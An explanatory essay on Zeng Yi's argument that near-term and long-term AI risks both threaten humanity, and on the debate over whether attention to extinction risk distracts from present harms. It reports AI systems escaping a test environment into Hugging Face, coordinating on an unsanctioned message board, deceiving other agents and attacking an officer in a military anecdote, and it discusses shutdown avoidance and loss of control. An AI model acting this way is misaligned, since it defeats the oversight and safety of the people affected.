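# Zeng Yi's case for treating near-term and long-term AI risk together

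## Who is Zeng Yi, and which split does he reject?

Zeng Yi is a Chinese computer scientist who holds that artificial intelligence (AI) threatens human survival in both the short term and the long term, and that governments and researchers should work on both dangers. He made this case in 2023, in an op-ed and in a briefing to the United Nations Security Council. In the briefing, he placed the risk of human extinction "in the short-term and the long-term", as quoted by the US research institute MIRI in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Western sources usually print his name as Yi Zeng, but he is not the Yi Zeng at a US university who publishes on attacks against language models.

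Near-term risk, which Zeng also calls "short-term", means harm from AI that exists or is about to exist, such as disinformation, bias or autonomous weapons. Long-term risk means harm from AI much more capable than today's. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, a Beijing centre that Zeng directed, defined two terms for advanced AI in its *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) "reaches the human level in all aspects of cognitive functions and abilities", and superintelligence surpasses that level in all of them. People often use AGI more loosely, for any AI that approaches or matches human ability across most tasks. The centre also wrote that AGI and superintelligence, unlike present machine intelligence,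 have life, a claim few other definitions include.

### A career on both sides

Zeng works on brain-inspired AI, which models intelligent machines on the structure and workings of the brain. His laboratory's page about him, BrainCog's *Yi Zeng*, lists him as director of the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Many biographies still place him there, but he appears to have moved during 2026. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) introduced him as a researcher at the Institute of Automation. By November, Xing (2026), in *乌镇声音｜曾毅*, an interview for the Chinese news site Guangming Online, listed him as a chair professor at the Gaoling School of AI of Renmin University and chair of the World Internet Conference's AI committee.

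He became known outside his field largely through the Beijing AI Principles of 25 May 2019, for which he was lead drafter. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led their release, and Tsinghua University, Peking University and an industry alliance were among the bodies that endorsed them that day. Most of the fifteen principles in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* concern standard topics for ethics codes of the period: privacy, discrimination, informed consent and the effect on jobs. The last, headed "Long-term Planning", recommends "continuous research on the potential risks" of superintelligence, AGI and augmented intelligence (human intelligence that technology enhances), and strategic designs so that "AI will always be beneficial to society and nature in the future". It sets no limit on what anyone may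 build, but it put superintelligence in the same short document as jobs and privacy four years before superintelligence became a common political topic.

His later roles show the same mixture. According to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, he is the founding director of the Center for Long-term AI and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He also directs a Beijing laboratory for "safe AI and superalignment". Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values and intentions, and superalignment is the same work for systems more capable than people. He has sat on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, the UNESCO expert group on the ethics of AI, and a World Health Organization group on AI in health. PhilPeople's *Yi Zeng* lists a second UNESCO group, on putting the organisation's AI ethics recommendation into practice. *Yi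 Zeng*, a profile from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, lists him as a non-resident senior fellow whose interests there include military AI and arms control.

People who study AI's harms tend to sort themselves under two labels. "AI ethics" usually means the researchers who work on present harms, and "AI safety" those who work on catastrophic risk, though the two groups overlap. Zeng has credentials in both. On the safety side, he signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between leading scientists from different countries. He also has a paper on red lines, meaning things that AI systems or their developers must never do. In April 2026 he spoke on Capitol Hill at an event that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on existential risk from AI, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG (2026), a governance institute in Beijing.

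Three months later he spoke about the safety of language models at a forum on AI ethics. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026), in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*, reported that his team had catalogued 176 types of negative human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current large models. Zeng took this to mean that many risks have yet to surface. The count is at most suggestive, because a behaviour's absence from today's models is no evidence that it is latent in them. But the study does illustrate his method, which is to start from conduct that an ethicist would recognise and ask what later systems might add.

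### What he signed, and why

Zeng signed two of the best-known public appeals about AI. In the first, from late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The second, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, followed in May 2023. It calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. At the time, TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, named Zeng as one of three Chinese experts who had endorsed the statement.

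Zeng's connection to a third appeal is less certain. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement on superintelligence that has since drawn almost 65,000 signatures. The statement, reprinted in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Lists of Zeng's positions often include this statement, but the evidence on record is an interview. China Daily published his views on the statement in February 2026 under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with safety as the top priority. The interview is good evidence that he sympathizes with the statement, though weaker than a signature would be.

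Zeng's reasons for signing the first of these documents concerned near-term risk, although the documents' titles might suggest that he specializes in the far future. In May 2023, Shen (2023) asked him in *对话曾毅*, an interview for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, why a pause was necessary. He answered that generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk could become an actual one within weeks, and that irresponsible development and use could do society marked and urgent harm in the short term. He said that companies were all rolling out large models, but few of them talked about how to prevent the risks.

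He then named two harms. The first was false information, which the technology can fabricate. When people can no longer believe what they see and hear, they stop trusting one another. The second was misplaced responsibility. Zeng described current AI as an information-processing tool that looks intelligent but has no real understanding and is not alive. Such a tool may assist human decisions, but organisations in many fields were already trying to replace people with it, and so were giving the duties of a responsible agent to something that cannot be one. Neither harm requires superintelligence, and the second depends on the machine being less capable than its users suppose.

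He told Shen that six months was a proposal, better than no preparation at all but too short to think the risks through and guard against them. He also considered AI as important as climate change and possibly more urgent.

The pause letter itself raised both near-term and long-term concerns. As Shen summarised it in an accompanying article, the letter asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with untruth and automate away even fulfilling jobs, and whether they should build non-human minds that might replace them. Zeng and three colleagues ran a survey within days of the letter, as a joint project of the Center for Long-term AI (CLAI) and the ethics centre (CAIEG). *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports the answers of 566 people in China who filled in an anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April. About 33 per cent wanted a six-month pause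 of some kind, 31 per cent opposed one and 30 per cent thought it would have no effect, while 91 per cent supported mandatory ethics, safety and governance frameworks for every large model in public-facing services. Those who favoured a pause mixed their worries much as the letter did, citing unemployment and misuse along with loss of control and threats to human existence. Since 92 per cent of the respondents already knew what giant AI models were, the figures describe an interested minority rather than the Chinese public.

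Governments have tended to separate the risks more clearly. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British hosts assigned different risks to different discussion groups. One group discussed loss of control over very advanced AI, and another discussed crime, elections and inequality. Zeng chaired a third, on unpredictable leaps in what AI systems can do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises each group's discussion, so the points listed under his name as chair are the group's and cannot count as his own views. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes his own closing remarks. Britain and the United States had just announced national AI safety institutes, and Zeng said that every country should have one, but that this was still "not enough" without an international network in which they worked together.

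### What "near-term" and "long-term" can mean

The division predates the summit, and Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, traced how researchers had come to use it for both two sets of issues and two groups of people. Near-term issues were those that society already faced as a direct result of recent progress in machine learning, such as data privacy, algorithmic bias and accidents with self-driving cars. Interest in long-term issues may have begun with superintelligence, and later widened to include effects on international security and the balance of power. In 2018, the researcher Seth Baum had named the two groups "presentists" and "futurists".

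By 2016 the scholar Kate Crawford was calling worry about existential risk a distraction from AI's real, present problems. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared such worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Some on the long-term side replied that their problems dwarfed any in the present. These are versions of the distraction objection, which holds that attention to one kind of AI risk takes attention, money or political will from a more important kind. The quarrel became public in 2023.

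Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the two labels conflate at least four separate questions: how capable the AI is, how far off its effects on society are, how certain and well understood those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each question has a range of answers rather than two. For example, a present harm from biased software that tells police where to patrol and a future risk from a superintelligence that escapes human control would fall on the four scales roughly as follows.

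| Dimension | Biased predictive policing | Loss of control over a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Systems already in use | AI far beyond today's |
| Impacts | People feel them now | Further off, and possibly permanent |
| Certainty | Fairly well understood | Speculative and disputed |
| Extremity | Grave for those affected, short of global catastrophe | Could end humanity |

Two labels seem to be enough for this pair, but not for other cases. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustice from today's algorithms might widen inequality irreversibly and for generations. That would be a long-term impact of a near-term capability. They suspect that researchers neglect such questions, along with AI's possible effects on particular sectors over five or ten years, because neither camp treats them as its own.

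An issue can also move from the long-term category toward the near-term one. In 2020, an AI system escaping its developers' control was a standard example of a long-term issue. In July 2026, as Zhao and colleagues reported, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither model was a superintelligence, and the harm was nowhere near extinction. But in terms of capability and certainty, part of what had been considered long-term was now closer to near-term.

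The labels also obscure what people disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who in 2016 cited a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not close. He was replying to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger famous. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument does not depend on superintelligence being close. Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to achieve anything. Other disputes are moral, such as whether people alive now have a stronger claim to help than people who will live later, and forecasts of AI progress could not settle them.

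Zeng's own claim about "extinction in the short term" is bold but coherent once the four dimensions are separated. It combines AI of roughly the present kind, effects that come soon, and the most extreme outcome possible. It can sound confused because extinction is the standard long-term risk. Being coherent doesn't make the claim true, and how certain it is must be argued for, as with any other claim.

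Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that researchers should say which dimension they mean and rely less on the words "near-term" and "long-term." Zeng still refers to short-term and long-term risk, and one of his institutions has "Long-term" in its name, but he rejects the idea that anyone must choose between them. Giving up the labels and rejecting the choice are independent positions. A person could give up the labels and still want nearly all the money to go to extreme risks, or keep them, as Zeng does, and want work on both. Because he keeps them, Zeng has to show that each kind of risk is serious enough to deserve the effort, and that effort spent on one doesn't leave too little for the other.

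## Why does he think both present and future AI could end humanity?

Zeng has never set out his whole argument in one place, but three texts contain most of it. In *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), an op-ed for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, he wrote that AI could threaten human survival in at least two ways, one long-term and one short-term. Six weeks later he briefed the UN Security Council at its first debate on AI, and its *9381st meeting* (2023) is the official record. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* (2026) is a transcript of an April 2026 Capitol Hill discussion that he joined from Beijing. The argument below is a rough reconstruction from all three texts, and the order and wording are not his.

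1. Current AI processes information but understands nothing, including what a human being is or what it means to die.
2. It therefore makes mistakes that people cannot predict, and it cannot recognise that an action endangers human survival.
3. It can exploit human weaknesses such as hostility, prejudice and distrust, by itself or in the hands of someone malicious.
4. People nevertheless give it decisions, and may not notice a dangerous one in time to stop it.
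5. So AI of the present kind could cause human extinction.
6. A superintelligence would be so far above people that it might see them as they see ants.
7. Nobody has given it a practical reason to protect people.
8. People could not restrain it once it existed.
9. So a superintelligence could also cause human extinction.

The Council's record differs on one point from the text Zeng published himself. According to the record, near-term and long-term AI both carry a risk of extinction because people have found no protection against an AI that exploits their weaknesses. In his own version, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), that reason applies only to the short term, and the long-term risk arises because superintelligence has no reason to protect anyone. The list follows his own version, which is closer to the op-ed.

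Zeng's case needs the claim that people could not restrain a superintelligence, but he doesn't quite make it. On Capitol Hill, where he described himself as one of the people behind the 2025 statement on superintelligence, he said only that no scientific evidence or practical method yet exists for keeping such a system safe enough. He added that completely safe AI may be mathematically impossible, and cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Turing showed that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Neither result prevents engineers from proving that a particular program never does a particular thing. Zeng's practical advice, to make AI as safe as possible before making it more powerful, doesn't depend on these theorems.

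### A nuclear decision, step by step

Zeng told the Council that humans should always make the final decision on the use of nuclear weapons, and he repeated the point on Capitol Hill. He did not describe either time how a machine might cause a launch, but one can construct most of a scenario from his premises.

Suppose that a nuclear power uses an AI system to combine radar, satellite and intelligence reports and recommend a response. One night the system receives a pattern of signals unlike any in its training data and reports an attack. The report is as fluent as its correct ones, so the officer on duty can't tell from the text that it is wrong. The system also recommends a launch without hesitation because, on Zeng's account, it doesn't understand what a launch would do to people. The officer has only a few minutes and too much information to review, the "cognitive overload" that Zeng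 warned the Council about. Zeng says AI companies want people to believe that their systems understand, and an officer who believes this will be inclined to accept the recommendation. The other side then detects the launch preparations, and its own AI system recommends striking first. If the two governments trusted each other, a phone call might still prevent war. But months of automated diplomacy could have weakened that trust, since Zeng also warned that AI used in diplomacy could exploit and amplify deception and distrust.

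In this scenario, a human makes the final decision, but that hardly matters because an officer can't think as fast as the system does. A treaty forbidding governments to hand over the decision wouldn't change that. Zeng seems to have seen the problem, since he asked the Council for human control that is "adequate, effective and responsible". In his lecture slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he even asks whether human control is bringing catastrophe. On Capitol Hill he said that loss of control depends on whether people give AI the decision, and on whether they can still perceive when and how to step in.

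Evidence that anything similar has happened is thin. Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, an account of Zeng's November 2025 lecture, quotes him as saying he knew of a true military case. In his account, a system ordered to eliminate targets no matter what classed an officer who tried to stop it as an obstruction and tried to attack him. Zeng named no army, date or source, so the story is weak evidence.

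It is also unclear how much of such a disaster AI would cause. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, covers only risks that AI directly causes. It excludes, for example, a case in which a psychopath asks an AI to confirm his plan to destroy humanity and mistakes its neutral analysis for approval. Yet Zeng said on Capitol Hill that a misunderstanding of current AI could by itself cause a catastrophe. The nuclear scenario falls somewhere between the two, because the machine makes the first error and people's misplaced trust then turns it into a disaster.

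### Extinction, or only catastrophe?

Zeng, Guan and colleagues define an existential event as one that affects everyone, does them the greatest possible harm and lasts indefinitely. A nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity without meeting that definition, if the survivors rebuilt. None of the three texts explains how a mistake by present-day AI, or a campaign of manipulation, would reach the last survivors, yet the briefing speaks of extinction. In 2026 Zeng said that AI could bring "catastrophic risk" without superintelligence, and his premises support that wording better than they support "extinction".

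He came closest to describing how AI could cause human extinction when he took questions after the Yenching Academy lecture. If people told an AI to finish a huge computation whatever it took, he said, it might eliminate humans to monopolise the computers. He presented this as a threat from current systems, but it is an old argument about superintelligence. In a version that textbooks credit to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Such a machine would have to be able to defeat everybody who tried to stop it, which present systems can't do.

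Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, offers Zeng a better argument. In the usual picture of AI catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, an abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The cause is typically a superintelligence. In the accumulative picture, smaller disruptions build up and aggravate one another, weakening institutions, markets and trust until a shock that a healthier world would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

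Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Some of the harms reinforce themselves, as when governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

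Much of Zeng's short-term path fits this picture. The op-ed says that synthetic disinformation has already greatly reduced social trust, and that global networks can magnify the risks. A nuclear exchange could then be the final shock, with survivors unable to rebuild because of the earlier damage.

The accumulative account still supports less than Zeng claims. It ends in irreversible collapse, which is existential but not necessarily extinction. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and allows for partial recoveries, so the account shows how a collapse could happen but not how likely it is. The process is slow, too. If the harm takes until 2040 or later to build up, "short-term" can describe only the kind of AI that causes it, and the collapse might come after superintelligence has arrived.

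### Does the argument need AI that understands nothing?

The claim that current AI only seems intelligent has become harder to defend. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Claude did not take over the Earth's resources in the process, though it had a mathematician guiding it and was nothing like Minsky's single-minded machine.)

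Zeng has a reply, because he uses "understanding" in an unusual sense. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* that understanding comes from thinking, and that a machine can think only if its builders give it a sense of self. They adapt Descartes, arguing that "I think, therefore I am" is a valid inference but "you think, therefore you are" is not. By this reasoning, proving a theorem, however difficult, would not show that Claude has a self.

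This saves the premise but weakens the argument Zeng bases on it. If understanding requires a self, a lack of understanding no longer explains why AI should make unpredictable mistakes, since a pocket calculator has no self and is very reliable.

The short-term path does not depend on the premise. It requires only that people rely on systems whose behaviour they cannot predict or check when it matters most. A system that knew exactly what death is and did not care would be at least as dangerous. The same paper also cites research in which language models induced false beliefs in other agents and carried out deceptive strategies, which is better evidence that they can model minds than that they cannot.

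Some evidence supports a narrower version of the premise. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in November 2026 that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the answer. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed were useful, and models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a radar signal means war also requires judgement, and nobody can check the answer by trying it out. Brilliance in mathematics might even add to the danger if it leads a defence ministry to trust the same system with such a question.

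### AI as a mirror

Zeng thinks a superintelligence would have the understanding that current AI lacks, but that it could be dangerous because it might not care about people. At the Capitol Hill event, Senator Sanders read him a remark in which he had asked why a superintelligence should treat people with kindness if people can't treat other forms of life that way. Zeng explained the remark by calling AI a "mirror". His institute had sorted the safety threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart for each in human society. He concluded that AI learns its harmful behaviour from human data, and he predicted that it could come to use every kind of misconduct that people have shown.

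In Zeng's account, near-term and long-term risks both arise because AI learns from the record of human behaviour. Present systems pick up deception and prejudice from that record and subject their users to both. A superintelligence could learn from it how the strong treat the weak. At the Yenching Academy, Zeng gave the example of a chatbot that is asked about people and ants and generally lists uses for ants, such as medicine, jam or animal feed. In his view, people would reduce both risks by behaving better now.

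The 94 classes are weaker evidence than he suggests. A human counterpart for each threat doesn't show that AI learned the threat from humans, especially when people drew up the categories. Some of the worst behaviour also has another explanation, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. A system with almost any goal has reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. This would be true even if its training data contained only examples of kindness.

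Zeng, Zhao and colleagues say that human data and human treatment of nature will "fundamentally determine" how a superintelligence treats humanity. They also hope for a superintelligence that learns morality from human societies but consciously discards human bias and selfishness. These two positions are in tension, because a superintelligence that can discard the bad in what humans teach it can presumably discard the good too, and then human example determines much less.

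Zeng hopes for a "super altruistic" AI, which led him to disagree openly with another speaker at the Capitol Hill event. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, had said that building superintelligence in the foreseeable future would most likely drive humanity extinct, as humans have done to other species. Zeng accepted the comparison but not the forecast, saying that people could become more humane and teach AI to be humane too. Krueger agreed that a good future was possible but said that people need more time to work out how to reach it.

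Zeng's plan has two parts, and both would have to succeed. People would supervise AI from outside, setting red lines and correcting it. They would also give AI a sense of self and, on that basis, empathy for others, while it is still weak enough for them to control. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues compare this second part to teaching a child. They don't guarantee that the plan would work, and they write that failure on either the human or the AI side would mean failure overall.

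The symbiosis principles, which Zeng and two colleagues drafted in January 2023, describe the society he wants. Under them, AGI and superintelligence should match or surpass humans in empathy, keep people safe and obey the law. Humans, in turn, should not do to other kinds of life what they would not want done to themselves, and should not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups unless human existence is at extreme risk. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance published the principles. The Center for Long-term AI, which wrote them, also recommends that developers gradually give AI consciousness, arguing that a conscious being can make safer decisions.

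These are risky recommendations if the rest of his argument is right. A superintelligence with a self and a protected claim to exist would be harder to switch off, and people might have to judge whether it posed an extreme risk while it was misleading them. The drafters expect that a superintelligence will probably surpass humans in empathy as well as intellect. But it could read people's feelings without caring about them, as a skilled fraudster does. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues concede part of this when they warn that an AI could use its understanding of other minds to deceive and manipulate.

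### How long is "long-term"?

In the op-ed, Zeng calls the risks of short-term AI "much more pressing", but just before that he writes that if people start investigating the long-term challenges now, they might be able to deal with them. This suggests that present AI needs safeguards immediately, while work on superintelligence needs to start early because the research will be slow. In the briefing he said that finding a reason for superintelligence to protect humankind might take decades.

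He did not say there when superintelligence would arrive, but Zeng, Guan and colleagues cite a 2021 survey, co-written by Zeng, in which the most common forecast for AGI was around 2050. If that forecast is right, a two-decade research programme begun in 2023 would finish in time, but they warned that AGI could come much sooner.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that 2050 may be too late an estimate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. METR found that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

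AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The estimate was uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

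Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was more cautious. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but he only moderately raised his estimate of how likely this is to lead to a runaway acceleration up to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. These forecasts don't establish a date, and METR's results on judgement give reason to doubt the earliest ones, but long-term risks can no longer be assumed to be decades away.

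One case already supports Zeng's fear that people may not notice in time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated for several days on an unsanctioned message board in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

Shorter timelines weaken the op-ed's ranking of the two risks more than its argument. If the solution takes twenty years and superintelligence takes five, starting early is not enough, and somebody has to hold the technology back. That is a good reason for Zeng to support a halt to superintelligence, as he now does. Shorter timelines also make both risks pressing at once, so calling one "much more pressing" no longer helps a government decide how to divide its money and attention between them.

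## Does concern about one kind of risk distract from the other?

The distraction objection became famous through a reply to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which Zeng had signed. The reply came on 31 March 2023, just over a week after the letter, from four researchers whose work it cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had earlier written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper critical of large language models. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, they wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, and they called it dangerous for people to distract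 themselves with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk, with technology executives among the signatories, and critics questioned the motives behind it. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Sætra and Danaher (2023) collected other reactions in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, including that of the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, who suspected an attempt to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act.

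In *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, Nature's editors explained how talk of doom might help AI companies. Governments that imagine AI as an all-powerful machine will compete to have it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Such talk also lets executives and technologists with similar backgrounds dominate the debate.

Some people took neither side. Alondra Nelson, a former adviser to President Biden, cited a working group whose members held that present harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention", according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Brauner and Chan (2023) made a similar case from the safety side in their Time magazine article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*.

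Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make the most careful version of the objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, which sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to a way of ranking risks that they attribute to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. Under this ranking, even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, multiplied by a practically infinite number of future people, outweighs any harm that affects only people now alive, so evidence about present harms can't change the result. They conclude that the two perspectives could in theory inform each other, but that one framework "is designed to override the other".

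They add that companies can worry about extinction comfortably, because either AI stays controllable and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. This argument fits the one-sentence statement, which made no specific request, better than the pause letter, which asked laboratories to stop work on their next products. A critic could reply that the letter had rich backers too. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, and Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI before leaving it on bad terms.

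### The complaint in the other direction

People who worry about extinction from AI seldom complain that AI ethics distracts from it. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, had expected to find each camp accusing the other of drawing attention away from its concerns. Häggström, a mathematician, places himself mainly on the safety side, so he had no obvious reason to miss his own camp's complaints. He found little from that side beyond an occasional snide remark by the AI safety pioneer Eliezer Yudkowsky and a comparison by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about AI. Hinton called the possibility that digital intelligence will replace humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently", but Gebru and Émile Torres, a critic of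 longtermism, cut those words when they quoted him.

Published research shows the same asymmetry. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classified 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. It found that 1.48 per cent of the ethics papers openly rejected the other field's view of the problem, compared with 0.34 per cent of the safety papers.

Hinton's comparison is only about how serious the risks are. A full argument for concentrating on extinction needs two more premises, but it doesn't need longtermism. Suppose AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Suppose also that many people already study present harms while few work on preventing extinction, and that few people have the skills for both. Then when a researcher moves from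 controlling advanced AI to auditing hiring software, the loss to the first field is greater than the gain to the second, and a programme that promises to cover every risk will do too little about the worst one.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) report a related complaint that demands for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes an engineer could make to a model. That would be a reason to expect less from each pound spent on ethics, but hardly a reason to expect less from a law against selling biased products, because such a law needs no new engineering.

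The premise about neglect looks weaker than it once did. Roytburg and Miller searched twelve major conferences from 2020 to 2025 and counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. But their safety category includes ordinary work on making systems robust, so the number of papers on extinction risk must be much smaller.

### Three kinds of competition

"Distraction" can mean that two causes compete for public attention, for money and researchers, or for political will. Critics often move between these meanings. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher quoted by Sætra and Danaher, said that research funding and attention were both limited. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a US research group, meant political will when she said that the pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (quoted in AI Now Institute, *Elon Musk and several other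 technologists call for a pause*).

Häggström points out that competition of any kind depends on whether the total is fixed. Suppose the public has 100 units of attention for AI's dangers, 20 for extinction and 80 for present harms. If attention to extinction rises to 40 and the total stays the same, attention to present harms falls to 60. But if the publicity also raises the total to 130, attention to present harms rises to 90. Häggström considers it an empirical question which model is right, and the answer need not be the same for all three resources. For example, a new donor can add to the money available, but a parliament has a limited number of sitting days.

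### Public attention

The best evidence about public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

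The existential headlines made people more inclined to think AI capable of catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction objection is right, these readers' ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Study | Participants | AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) |
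|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000, US | +0.18 | not reported | not reported |
| May 2024 | 3,000, US and UK | not reported | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800, US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 supports the objection. It just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested (adjusted P = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third study. The only result in the table that was clearly significant after the correction was the rise of 0.18, which is in the opposite direction. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

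Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, took this to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes more cautiously told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her wording is closer to what the experiments can support. Reading five headlines on one occasion is much less exposure than years of news coverage. The control group read nothing, so the experiments did not test what happens when an article about extinction replaces one about bias, as it may in a real newspaper, and readers miss what they would have learned from it. Survey respondents can also give every risk a ten, but legislators and funders have limited time and money, and a survey of the public doesn't show how they choose.

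Two other studies, both from 2023, support the same conclusion. Häggström reports that in an experiment by D. Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems. E. Grunewald compared several measures of interest in AI ethics before and after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, and found that attention and resources had grown substantially by the end of the year. But ChatGPT had appeared only months before the warnings and could have raised interest in every kind of AI risk.

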